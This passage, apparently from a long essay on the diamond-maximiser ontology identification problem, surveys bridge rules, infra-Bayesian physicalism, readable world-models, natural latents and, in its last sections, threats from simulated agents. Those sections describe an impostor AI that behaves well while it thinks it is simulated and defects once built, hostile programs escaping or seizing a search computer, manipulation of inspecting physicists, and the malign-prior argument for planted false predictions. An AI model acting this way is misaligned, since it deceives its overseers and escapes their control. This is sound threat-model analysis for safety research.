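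Bridge rules also give too much importance to events that look simple to the agent. "Physics works normally until every pixel goes black, and then everything changes" is only slightly longer than "physics works normally", because the pixels are part of the agent's data. The agent would therefore take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera could change the laws of physics. The same exception would require a very long description in terms of atoms, because the camera is a complicated object with no special role in nature.

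One could instead give every candidate universe a translation into the terms of the goal, much like de Blanc's maps between two models. Kosoy and Appel object that such a translation is another bridge rule. In their example, an agent that values paperclips could take seriously the idea that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips turn red, because "all the paperclips are red" is easy to state in the terms of its goal.

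### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's alternative avoids bridge rules by considering which computations a universe carries out. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a theory for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent replaces the ordinary Bayesian agent's single probability distribution with a set of distributions. It has no opinion about which is correct and judges each policy by the worst result the set allows.

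The hypotheses in this framework are joint beliefs about physics and mathematics:

- $\Phi$ is a set of possible physical states. Each hypothesis can have a different one, so one hypothesis can use atoms and another can use fields.
- $\Gamma$ is a set of tables. Each table gives an output for every program in some large finite collection. The agent hasn't run all these programs, so it doesn't know which table is correct.
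- $\Theta$ is the belief itself, which connects tables with physical states. For example, it might connect the output of a program that calculates Jupiter's orbit with where Jupiter appears in the sky.

A function called the bridge transform then works out which programs the universe runs. The idea is that if a universe runs a program, its physical state depends on the output. To each table $y$ and physical state $x$, the transform adds a set of tables $\alpha$ that includes $y$. The tables in $\alpha$ are those that the physical world cannot tell apart. If they all agree on a program's output, the universe runs that program. A weighted collection $\theta$ of triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ belongs to the transformed belief if it passes this test:

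$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi}\big[\chi_{y \in \alpha} \; s_*\theta\big] \in \Theta \quad \text{for every function } s : \Gamma \to \Gamma$$

The symbol $s_*$ replaces the table in each triple with another, $\chi$ removes triples whose new table is outside $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$. The original belief must have allowed whatever is left. In other words, changing the mathematics in ways that don't affect the physical world must never lead to a contradiction.

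Suppose there is only one program, and it outputs 0 or 1. The agent doesn't know which, but believes a lamp is red if the output is 0 and green if it is 1. The lamp is red. If the universe weren't running the program, $\alpha$ would contain both outputs. The test could then change 0 to 1, giving an output of 1 with a red lamp, which the belief rules out. So $\alpha$ can contain only 0, and the universe runs the program. If the agent instead believed the lamp would be red either way, the change wouldn't contradict its belief, and the program might not be running.

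When the connection is only probable, the answer is a probability too. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the distributions over physical states for the two outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the agent can give to the program not running is:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |\phi_0(x) - \phi_1(x)|$$

If the lamp is red 90% of the time for output 0 and 20% of the time for output 1, this is $1 - \frac{1}{2}(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.3$, so the program runs with probability at least 0.7. The transform can't give an upper limit below 1, because a closer look at the universe might always reveal more computations.

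This only works if the agent doesn't express its uncertainty about the output as a probability. Kosoy explains in the comments on the post that, with ordinary probabilities, the transform treats nearly every program as always running.

The agent finds itself by looking for its own source code. A hypothesis contains a copy of the agent with a given history if the universe it describes runs the agent's program on that history. This handles some of the cases that defeat the search for a sensor record, such as a backup disk, which contains the record but doesn't run the agent. A universe that runs the agent on every possible history contains far too many copies, but it typically has little influence on the agent's decisions, because everything happens there whatever the agent does. Simulated copies still count, however.

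### Can it express the amount of diamond?

The agent tries to minimise a loss function that depends only on the correct table $y$ and the set $\alpha$. Every hypothesis passes through the bridge transform, so the same loss function applies to all of them, whatever physics they describe. Kosoy says the framework solves ontology identification by treating facts about computations as the correct ontology. Anyone who wants the agent to make diamonds must therefore describe diamonds as computations.

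Kosoy and Appel propose that the designers write down a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition, such as classical chemistry or non-relativistic quantum mechanics. A history described by that theory counts as real if the universe runs the computations that produce it from its initial conditions. They give a full formula for a simpler goal, which is to create as many "gliders" as possible in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. The loss is:

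$$L_{\text{phys}}(\alpha) = \min_{(C,h) \in Z_\alpha} \; \max_{g \,:\, g|_C = h} L(g)$$

$C$ is a finite region of space and time that includes everything that could have affected it, and $h$ gives the state of every cell in the region. $Z_\alpha$ contains the regions whose history the universe has computed. For each region, the formula finds the worst case among all complete histories $g$ that agree with $h$, then selects the region whose worst case is best.

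Suppose the loss is minus the number of gliders, and the universe runs two unconnected histories, one with at least 40 gliders and the other with at least 100. The loss is then $-100$, not $-140$. Similarly, diamonds would add up only within a single history. Kosoy says that a sum over programs would also be possible.

So the framework can probably express a goal about diamonds, with some gaps. Kosoy and Appel say the same method should work for a theory of physics, but they leave open what to do if the theory involves chance, as standard quantum mechanics does. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later outlined how quantum mechanics might fit into the framework, but described the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

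The designers also still have to write down some physics. Unlike in AIXI-atomic, a mistake in the theory that defines diamond does not stop the agent from believing the truth about the universe. The theory can also be incomplete, since infra-Bayesian beliefs can leave some steps undetermined. But if the theory is false, for example because it defines diamond using atoms that can never decay, the real universe might not run the computations it describes. The agent could then find that nothing it does affects its loss.

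The agent also might not make real diamonds. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) summarises the underlying view as saying that a thing exists if the universe carries out the right computation, anywhere and in any way. A faithful simulation of a diamond would then be as good as a real one. Simulating an atom normally takes many atoms of hardware, so making real diamond may usually take fewer resources. But the agent could choose a simulation that starts out full of diamond, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer the real thing. Yudkowsky's definition counts carbon nuclei, so the simulation would score zero under it.

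The best-known objection to the framework matters less for a diamond maximiser. The framework requires that the loss never increase when the universe runs more computations, so destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome and adding an unconnected world can never make things worse. About a year after the original post, Kosoy called the conflict between this requirement and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. A diamond maximiser ranks no world below nothing, because extra diamond never counts against an outcome. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that remove the requirement.

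### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps AIXI's method of prediction but puts the agent inside its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that contains both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions along with its inputs, and it learns about itself and the world together. The hypotheses include all computable universes, and those with shorter descriptions get more weight. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle lets agents of this kind also predict one another consistently.

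This helps with the rival agents that Yudkowsky's unreflective version leaves out, since AIXI's usual hypotheses don't include agents as powerful as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues also show that universes containing similar agents take fewer bits to describe, so an agent with a simplicity prior expects others like it to behave as it does. The agent can therefore justify cooperating with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray.

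But it doesn't help the agent find diamonds. A universe in this framework is a source of predictions about actions and inputs, and programs A and B still make the same predictions. Predicting the agent's own actions too doesn't distinguish the programs, since the same rule for pressing the button produces the same record with both.

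## Would world-models with a visible structure make diamonds findable?

AIXI-atomic could count the diamonds in every universe it considered, but the real universe was not among them. AIXI does consider the real universe but can't find diamonds in it. As a middle course, Yudkowsky suggests writing every hypothesis in a language that people can inspect and that can still account for any computable stream of sensor data. This would exclude most programs as hypotheses, but the designers could then search for diamond in whichever model the agent came to believe.

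### Causal networks

Yudkowsky's example of such a language is the dynamic Bayesian network. It lists variables and gives each one a rule for calculating the probabilities of its next value from the current values of a few others, its causes. A network for a webcam pointed at a table might have variables for whether a diamond is on the table ($D$), whether the lamp is on ($L$), and whether the webcam shows a diamond ($P$). The rule for $P$ might give it a 99% chance of being true if $D$ and $L$ were both true one step earlier, and a 1% chance otherwise. The network explicitly lists $D$ as a cause of $P$, whereas an ordinary program could make the same predictions without listing causes.

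A network can represent any computer with limited memory, which is also its weakness. A computer's circuits set each bit of memory from a few other bits, so a network can have one variable per bit and use the circuits as its rules. It can then run any program that fits in the memory, including one that predicts the webcam by simulating a civilisation of forecasters. The listed causes would be accurate, but the designers would learn from them only that, for example, bit 4,012 depends on bits 17 and 3,305.

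Whether the agent believes such a network depends on its length. Suppose a network for a computer takes 10,000 bits to describe and the program it runs takes another 5,000. If a network with variables for lamps and stones predicts equally well and takes 12,000 bits, a simplicity prior gives it $2^{3{,}000}$ times as much weight as the computer. If the lamps-and-stones network takes 20,000 bits instead, the computer gets $2^{5{,}000}$ times as much weight. The computer's description has a fixed length, so the prior gives the computer more weight whenever its program is over 10,000 bits shorter than the lamps-and-stones network.

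Yudkowsky hopes for a richer language with objects, causes and categories of similar things built in. The shortest accurate description of our world in that language might include diamond as a category, which the designers could then find. He doesn't supply the language, and whether the shortest description would have this form depends on the world as well as the language.

### Models with several levels

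A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, so no realistic agent would list them all. It would store something like "0.2 grams of diamond, this shape, in this drawer". It would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when designing a reactor, while knowing that a wing consists of atoms and an atom contains a nucleus. Yudkowsky calls this kind of world-model a multi-level map.

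Unlimited computing power reduces the need for levels but doesn't remove it. The simulator in the diamond search uses them because physicists have no single theory to run from the bottom up. Levels also help find the goal, since diamond may be easy to recognise among materials but very hard among the values of a quantum field.

But the goal has to keep working when the agent moves between levels. If the agent counts diamond both as materials and as atoms, it counts every stone twice. Counting only atoms avoids this, but the count can fail even if the agent learns no new physics. Suppose the agent starts storing a crystal as an outline and a repeating pattern, which takes far less memory than a list of atoms. A function that counts records of carbon atoms would then return zero, even though the agent's beliefs about the stone haven't changed.

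Yudkowsky expects discoveries about efficient storage to come much earlier than discoveries about physics, so designers would face ontology identification well before their AI did any original science. When he wrote, he knew of no proposal for how probability should work across several levels, even assuming infinite computing power. He thought a theory of just two levels, with a meaningful way to switch between them, would be major progress.

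### Finding diamond in a readable model

Even in a readable model, the word "diamond" won't be attached to the right variable. One way to find that variable is to describe diamond's structure without using the model's own names. Yudkowsky sketches a search for things $W$, each made of six smaller things $X$ near six $Y$ and six $Z$, where each $W$ shares some of its $X$s with four other $W$s arranged in a tetrahedron. $W$ is a carbon atom, and $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are electrons, protons and neutrons. A program could search any model for this pattern and run again whenever the model changed, so nobody would have to reconnect the goal to the model by hand.

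The pattern also fits a large classroom model of a crystal if its "atoms" are made of red, blue and white beads and neighbours share red ones. The designers could exclude the beads by requiring each $Y$ to be about 1,836 times as heavy as each $X$, which is true of protons and electrons in any units. But each added detail may be missing from the agent's model. Yudkowsky's sketch already misses the roughly 1% of natural carbon atoms that have seven neutrons. In a quantum model of a crystal, the outer electrons spread through the whole stone, so a program looking for six $X$s in each $W$ might find no diamond.

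Another way is to show the agent pictures of diamonds and tell it that diamond caused them. In a causal network, a program can follow the causes back from the pixels through the camera's sensor, the light, the stone, the lamp, the photographer and the pressure deep in the Earth that formed the crystal. Comparing many pictures narrows down the possible causes, but if one photographer took them all, she fits as well as the stone does. More varied pictures would rule her out, but not "light of this pattern entering a lens", which is part of the chain every time and which a screen can easily produce. The designers could add pictures of screens labelled "not diamond", but they would have to think of each imitation beforehand.

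The programmers could also inspect the model themselves and label the right variable. Q Home (2025), in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, describes how video game players do this to get infinite lives. The player loses a life and discards every variable in the game's memory that didn't decrease, then gains a life and discards every variable that didn't increase, and repeats this until only a few remain. Often two are left, one for the actual number of lives and one for the number on the screen. Changing only the second alters the display without giving the player more lives.

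A programmer who made the same mistake with diamonds would give the agent a goal about pictures. Changing one variable and watching the other would expose the error, and a readable model makes this test easy. But Yudkowsky points out that somebody has to repeat the inspection after every change of ontology. If the agent keeps acting while it revises its physics, it may pursue an outdated label.

### Hibbard's agent and the hidden variable

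Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* puts this approach into a formal agent. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and only then calculates utility from what the model contains. Its designers can't name the model's variables in advance, so they write a specification, and a matching program looks for whatever fits it. From the history $h$ of actions and observations, the agent picks the single most probable model $q_0$, then averages its utility over the hidden states $z$ that the model allows:

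$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-\ell(q)} \qquad\qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

The models are dynamic Bayesian networks, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of network $q$. In Hibbard's worked example, the environment has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each 0 or 1. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. With probability 0.99, $s$ becomes 1 if $r$ and $v$ differed and 0 if they matched. Otherwise, it takes the opposite value. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace both readings with any values it chooses.

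The goal is to set an action bit $a$ equal to "the environment variable that is not observed". If the rare reversal doesn't happen, the environment repeats every seven steps:

| Step | $s$ (seen) | $r$ (hidden) | $v$ (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two bits have only four combinations, so they can't keep track of a cycle of seven. The agent can also turn the delusion box on for a few steps, turn it off, and find that the cycle has usually continued correctly in the meantime. Something outside its sensors must therefore be storing the position. Hibbard used a short program to check every alternative set of rules of the same simple form, and only the true set reproduces the cycle. After a training period, the agent will very probably have learned the right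 network, and exactly one variable in it fits the specification.

This agent has no reason to delude itself. With the box off, it always knows $r$, because $r$ is the previous reading of $s$. After one step with the box on, its best guess about $r$ is right 99% of the time, and after a hundred steps, about 66% of the time. The agent's model predicts this loss of accuracy, so the agent leaves the box off. Ring and Orseau's argument that agents choose the box still holds for the agents they considered, whose utility depends only on observations.

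The preference for short models leads the agent to choose a network that stores $r$ over one that stores its opposite. The two networks make identical predictions, but an agent that matched $a$ to the opposite of $r$ would be wrong at every step. The network that stores the opposite is longer because its rules need two extra negations. In the previous section's programs, a stored 1 could stand for a diamond or for its absence, and length did not help the agent tell which.

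Hibbard says the method can't work if the designers know nothing about the environment, and that the specification may match no variable or several. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that fit, such as a person's name, address and photograph. He assumes that the matching program exists, and gives examples instead of a proof for agents in general. He also notes that nobody has an algorithm for finding the most probable model. An agent could learn a false rule from a coincidence, for instance if the rare reversals happened at the same time as one of its own actions.

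The specification in the example works by elimination, which is possible because only one variable is hidden. In a model of the universe, almost everything is hidden, so a specification for diamond would have to use one of the methods above and could fail in the same ways. But if the match is right, Hibbard's result is valuable, because an agent whose utility depends on $D$ gains nothing from a picture on a screen that doesn't change $D$.

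### Do good models share concepts?

All these methods require the agent's model to contain something that corresponds to diamond. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives some reasons to expect shared concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the possible meanings. Modern neural networks also seem to converge largely on common internal representations. But this evidence is about human minds and networks that people built, and arbitrary programs might be very different.

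They also prove a theorem about when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains its concept. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't itself one of them. Alice and Bob have models with latent variables $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, and the theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement:** both models give the same probabilities for two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
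- **Mediation:** each agent's latent explains everything the two observations have in common, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, so that $H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Given agreement and mediation, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no further information about a distant one.

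Bob's latent must determine Alice's, because everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to pass through Bob's latent, and redundancy makes Alice's latent something they share. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it trivially explains what $X_1$ has in common with $X_2$. Alice's guarantee then requires $X_1$ to determine her latent, and the same argument applies to $X_2$.

The result also holds approximately:

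$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ are the errors in mediation and redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch predicts the majority side of the first with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias explains everything the batches share, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$, and it determines the first batch's majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

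We can apply the theorem to programs A and B from the previous section, which make the same predictions but store different numbers of 1s. If their bits start at random and the agent leaves the button alone for two steps, the two outputs are always equal. Their common value is a natural latent, so both programs must contain it. A stores it as $x$, and B encodes it as whether $u$ and $v$ differ. The number of stored 1s in B is not redundant, because an output of 0 is consistent with either zero or two 1s. The theorem therefore rules out the programmer's bad guess about what the 1s represent. But the natural latent here is just the sensor's output, which AIXI could already maximise.

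Diamond does better than this, at least within a single stone. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the atomic states of two separate pieces of a stone. Each piece alone shows what the material is. "Diamond" isn't a natural latent by itself, because the pieces also share similar temperatures, impurities and crystal orientations, but the material and those other properties together plausibly are one. The first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's variable, and the material is redundant because either piece reveals it. Any model that fully explains why the two pieces resemble each other must therefore contain the information that the stone is diamond.

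However, an agent with a webcam doesn't observe atomic states. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are photographs, and one in ten stones that look like diamond in both is a fake. A photograph of such a stone leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the stone is real. Twice that is 0.94 bits, almost the full uncertainty of a yes-or-no question, so the theorem guarantees next to nothing about these stones. X-ray measurements would help, but the instruments would still limit the concept's accuracy.

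The total amount of diamond in the universe isn't redundant either, since examining one galaxy doesn't reveal how much diamond another contains. The agent would have to find all the diamond and add it up. The theorem also doesn't show where the concept is in Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do the hard work of matching words to latents, and that in some systems no natural latent exists.

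### Compressing the world into readable code

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, sets out a plan to produce a readable world-model by compression. He would search for the shortest description of a large and varied body of data, measuring length in a language that people already read, such as Python. He wants a model with no goals rather than any kind of maximiser. People could consult it for knowledge such as how to upload a mind or align an AI.

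Compression favours descriptions that define a common thing once and then refer to it. Suppose the data contain 1,000 diamonds, and each takes 500 bits to describe from scratch but only 50 once the description has defined diamond. If the definition takes 200 bits, including it shortens the description by 449,800 bits. A good compressor would therefore include it, and anyone reading the description could look it up.

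If Python is a poor language for physics, Ruthenis expects the shortest description to begin by defining a better one. He argues that it would do so in simple steps, each readable by someone who had followed the earlier ones. An opaque block such as a neural network would add a lot of length, because the description would have to list every parameter. Understanding the result would still be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, but the reader would have somewhere to start.

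This relies on our universe being what Ruthenis calls "well-abstracting", meaning that the state of a large object captures the information its parts have in common. His main evidence is that people understand the world this way, in terms of cells and organs or companies and economies. That is good evidence about the parts of the world people understand, but weaker evidence about the rest.

A commenter on the series raised an objection that is especially serious for the diamond-maximiser problem. If the fundamental laws are simple, the laws and the starting state already generate the whole history, including every diamond, so adding a definition of diamond makes the description longer. With unlimited computation, the shortest model might therefore be fundamental physics with no diamonds marked in it. The commenter suggested that constant random noise might solve this, because large structures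 survive noise better than small details do. A limit on running time should also help, since a model that couldn't simulate every atom would need shortcuts. The objection is less damaging to Ruthenis's own plan, because he wants a method that works with realistic computing power.

The plan is at an early stage. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning one abstraction from a fixed set of parts well developed, and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* starts with that case, assuming complete low-level histories of several universes. Abstractions can also move from one set of parts to another, as a glider does when it crosses the grid in the Game of Life. He hasn't yet formalised how to recognise them when they move, and he has only preliminary ideas for cutting raw data into suitable samples. His optimistic estimate was three to five years, though he expects significant parts of the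 plan to be wrong. His online profile says he is working on it and looking for funders.

### Models built from what people can comprehend

Q Home, a pseudonymous writer, proposes a different restriction. People can only come to care about things they could in principle understand or influence, so the variables that matter to them should behave fairly simply. For example, these variables tend to move smoothly and slowly, and don't have countless separate parts. The designers would rank all variables by how comprehensible they are, build a model from those easiest to understand, then build a second, more accurate model that also allows slightly harder ones, and so on. Each model should be readable because it differs only a little from the one before.

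This only requires human concepts to be simple for humans, whereas the hope for natural latents requires other kinds of mind to share those concepts. In later comments, Q Home adds that the models should resemble the patterns in the sensor data. If a simple program can describe how dog-shaped patches of pixels behave, then a program with a very similar structure should describe the physical dogs that cause them, and the dogs would be easy to find in that second program. Q Home concedes that this isn't obvious.

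*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* ranks the clouds of atoms that we call diamonds in the group that is easiest to comprehend, ahead of individual atoms, photons and quantum entanglements. But images of diamonds are in the same group, so comprehensibility alone doesn't distinguish a diamond from a picture of one. The designers would still have to trace causes or inspect the model to tell them apart. Q Home also hasn't given exact definitions of comprehensibility or of similarity between models, and the proposal can't be tested without them.

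### Cases on which human concepts are silent

A method that found ordinary diamonds would still face cases that people have never had to decide, such as carbon-14. The earlier puzzle about where an automatic method would get its information on human values comes from a longer argument, whose proponents doubt that any such method can be both safe and useful. They imagine a method that studies a predictive model to answer a question such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. It learns from a limited set of easy cases, which people have answered perfectly. To be safe, it must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to be useful, it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

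The proponents then add the newly answered cases to the easy set and run the method again. They argue that if the method can always extend its answers, it will eventually answer every case, including those where people would have to revise their concepts first. People revise concepts to suit their purposes, but the training data contained only factual answers.

Their best example is a surgical robot that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves, because its reversed chemistry can't use any food on Earth. Turning a diamond into its mirror image does no harm. To ignore the change for diamonds but not for dogs, a method would apparently need information about what we want from each.

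"Always extends" doesn't imply "answers everything", as one critic showed with a simple case. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short essays. In each round, the method learns to ignore one more blank space at the end. It keeps answering new cases forever without learning anything about longer essays. The argument also depends heavily on the requirement of perfect safety. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake, 100 rounds would all be correct only about 37% of the time.

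The same critic also argued that the two requirements conflict from the start. Two different concepts can agree on every easy case and disagree on a new one, so a method that must never be wrong has to refuse the new case. The proponents reply that the same reasoning would show that a classifier can't learn to tell cats from dogs. But ordinary classifiers don't come with a guarantee that they will never be wrong, so the comparison doesn't answer the objection to a method that needs one. The proponents describe the work as early-stage and say they haven't found a formal proof of impossibility.

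The method could also label doubtful cases "ambiguous", and the agent could choose plans whose results are clear. A diamond maximiser would lose little by this, since it can fill galaxies with stones that everyone would agree are diamonds. But the method still has to recognise which cases are doubtful, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have called the dog a clear case. This risk is smaller for diamonds because the goal depends only on protons and bonds, so the designers can work out in advance that a mirror image makes no difference.

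## Could agents inside the candidate universes bias the result?

A search that simulates every candidate universe also simulates the intelligent beings who live there. The proposal's author considers this its most worrying problem, because some of those beings might manipulate the search for their own ends. Making the world-models readable would not remove the beings.

One boundary condition requires billions of approximate humans on Earth, so every surviving universe contains a civilisation. Many of the rejected universes presumably contain civilisations too, since the simulator has to run a universe before it can reject it. The design search then adds every AI that fits in the supercomputer's memory. Some of these agents could work out that they are in a simulation and that somebody outside will act on its results. If they also cared about what happens outside, they would have a reason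 to influence those results. A large enough search will come across agents with almost any goal, including hostile ones that nobody deliberately built.

### Scores and pictures

In the design search, each simulation returns only its diamond score. An agent could try to get a particular design built by raising that design's score, but if the score accurately measures diamond, the agent would have to make diamond to raise it. The author is happy with this outcome because the designers want diamond.

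That reply assumes the design will behave the same way in reality. An AI with some other goal could make diamond while it believed it was in a simulation, then pursue its own goal once somebody built it. It could never detect a perfect simulation, but the proposed simulator is approximate, so a physics experiment might reveal the difference. Also, although each simulation returns one number, the search returns a complete memory of $n$ bits, which the designers load into a machine before switching it on.

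Picking the very best design gives some protection. If an impostor gives up even a gram of diamond to test whether its world is real, an otherwise identical design that skips the test will beat it. But an impostor that could tell this from observations it needed anyway would lose no diamond.

The author thinks the search for a world-model is more exposed to manipulation, because physicists have to examine what is in the simulations before they can revise the laws. A detailed picture of a universe can contain false evidence, arguments and threats. The author's deliberately absurd example is a universe whose stars spell out an order to end the project or go to hell.

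Agents' influence depends largely on how the physicists choose which universes to look at. If the computer shows them only "interesting" universes, an agent that wants their attention can guess what they would find interesting and provide it. But it cannot guess the concentration of a gas at one sensor at one moment, so the author thinks it may be safer to select universes by their boundary conditions alone, but calls this speculative. An agent that had to match 1,000 unpredictable bits would succeed with a probability of $2^{-1000}$, no better than chance. An exhaustive search will still include some agents that match by luck, but they will no longer have an advantage.

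The physicists could limit what an agent could show them by looking only at averages, or at a small piece of each universe, but this would make their work much harder. Simulating the physicists' brains might fit all the revising into one run, but it would expose them to even more universes. The author suggests having a second simulated physicist watch the first for signs of manipulation, with others watching them in turn. This would catch some failures, though whatever fools one physicist may also fool a colleague with the same training.

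The discussion so far has been limited to agents that can affect the world only through the search's official output. This limit holds by definition in Yudkowsky's unreflective version of the problem, where the computer is outside the universe. A physical computer also has side effects, such as heat, and may have faults that a simulated program could exploit. The author expects hostile agents to find many ways out of such a machine, even during the design search, and thinks they would probably disable it or take it over in the first search anyone ran. This is a guess, but the sealed box offers little protection against a takeover, because a program that controlled the computer could choose what went into the supercomputer's memory and wait for the box to open.

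### How a simple universe could manipulate predictions

Simulated agents might distort an AI's predictions even if nobody looks inside the simulations. Paul Christiano argued this in 2016 about the Solomonoff prior, AIXI's simplicity prior over all programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) fills in the steps of the argument and adds examples.

Suppose an AI uses this prior to predict what a camera will record. The honest hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads off the camera's data. Its rival, like the earlier program that simulates forecasters, runs a different, simpler universe and reads off some part of that instead. The argument then goes as follows:

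1. A short program can generate a universe that lasts long enough for life to evolve, since the prior ignores running time.
2. Intelligent agents spread and eventually control much of their universe.
3. They discover that their physics is simple. They infer that anyone elsewhere who uses a simplicity prior gives weight to programs that generate their universe.
4. They work out which parts of their universe a short program might read as its output, and take control of some of those parts.
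5. They simulate other universes, look for predictions that will affect important decisions, and output accurate data for those cases.
6. At a moment that matters to them, they output something false that leads the user to act as they wish.

Both hypotheses make the same predictions until the last step, so the AI's past observations can't tell them apart.

Xu argues that the hostile program doesn't have to be longer to switch from accurate predictions to false ones, because it needs no instruction to switch. It contains only the rules of a universe, and the agents who evolve there plan the switch themselves.

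The shortest description of our camera could use a shortcut: simulating another universe with clever agents in it. Xu compares this to a programming language in which programmers have to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in that language is to use one command that opens an ordinary language, then write the rest there.

### Comparing the lengths

The argument depends on whether the hostile description is shorter than the honest one. All the figures in the table below are invented, and the honest ones come from the earlier discussion of bridge rules. The table leaves out the bits needed for unpredictable readings because both hypotheses need the same number.

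| Part of the description | Honest hypothesis | Hostile hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 1,000 bits | 500 bits |
| Which part of the universe to read | 10,000 bits | 500 bits |
| Which camera the agents imitate | None | 9,000 bits |
| Total | 11,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

The hostile hypothesis gets $2^{1{,}000}$ times as much weight as the honest one, so the agents control the prediction. If specifying the camera they imitate took 11,000 bits instead of 9,000, the honest hypothesis would outweigh the hostile one by the same factor.

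The agents might specify the camera in fewer bits because they only consider data that somebody uses for an important decision. The honest program must pick out the camera from everything in the universe, including rocks and clouds of dust. Xu guesses that the agents would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand. Ignoring everything else concentrates their effort by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, which saves about 30 to 40 bits. That saving would determine which total is smaller only if the two were already close.

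Xu also uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate how many bytes it takes to describe a universe with intelligent life. He allows about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a way to read the output, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. Eight bytes would describe a pattern on an 8-by-8 grid, but nobody has shown that any such pattern leads to intelligent life. Xu compares his range with the facts that identify an important decision made with the prior, which take at least a megabyte to describe. But the agents have to identify the same decision, so they gain an advantage here only if they can do it in fewer bits.

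Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, in which both universes have the same laws $P$. If $K$ is the length of the shortest description, the two totals are:

$$\text{honest} = K(P) + K(I_{\text{real}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the real planet})$$

$$\text{hostile} = K(P) + K(I_{\text{sim}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to a simulated planet})$$

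$I_{\text{real}}$ and $I_{\text{sim}}$ are the starting conditions of our universe and the simulators' universe. The simulators' technology adds no length, because it develops by itself as the laws run. The total lengths could therefore be about equal, and the simulators might run a trillion copies of our planet.

Those copies add less weight than you might expect from their number. Pointing to one copy among a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, which divides each copy's weight by about a trillion. In the comments on his post, Wyeth likewise says a trillion simulations don't get a trillion times the weight of one. He thinks the comparison depends on whether specifying the simulators' physics takes more bits than pointing to the AI in our own universe. He doesn't know whether it does, but he doubts the simulators have a large advantage.

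### Objections to the argument

A critic in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the agents can't know which part of their universe the program reads. If a machine has 80 instructions that could each write 0, write 1 or do nothing, there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules. Guessing the right one takes about 127 bits, and intelligence doesn't help. Christiano replies that the honest hypothesis has a similar problem, since very few rules happen to read one particular camera on one planet. The agents can ignore rules they have no way to affect and try to control many of the others at once. He adds that they needn't be very committed, because a civilisation that makes the attempt with only 1% probability loses just 7 bits. He is right that only the difference in bits between the two hypotheses matters, but nobody has calculated the number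 for either one.

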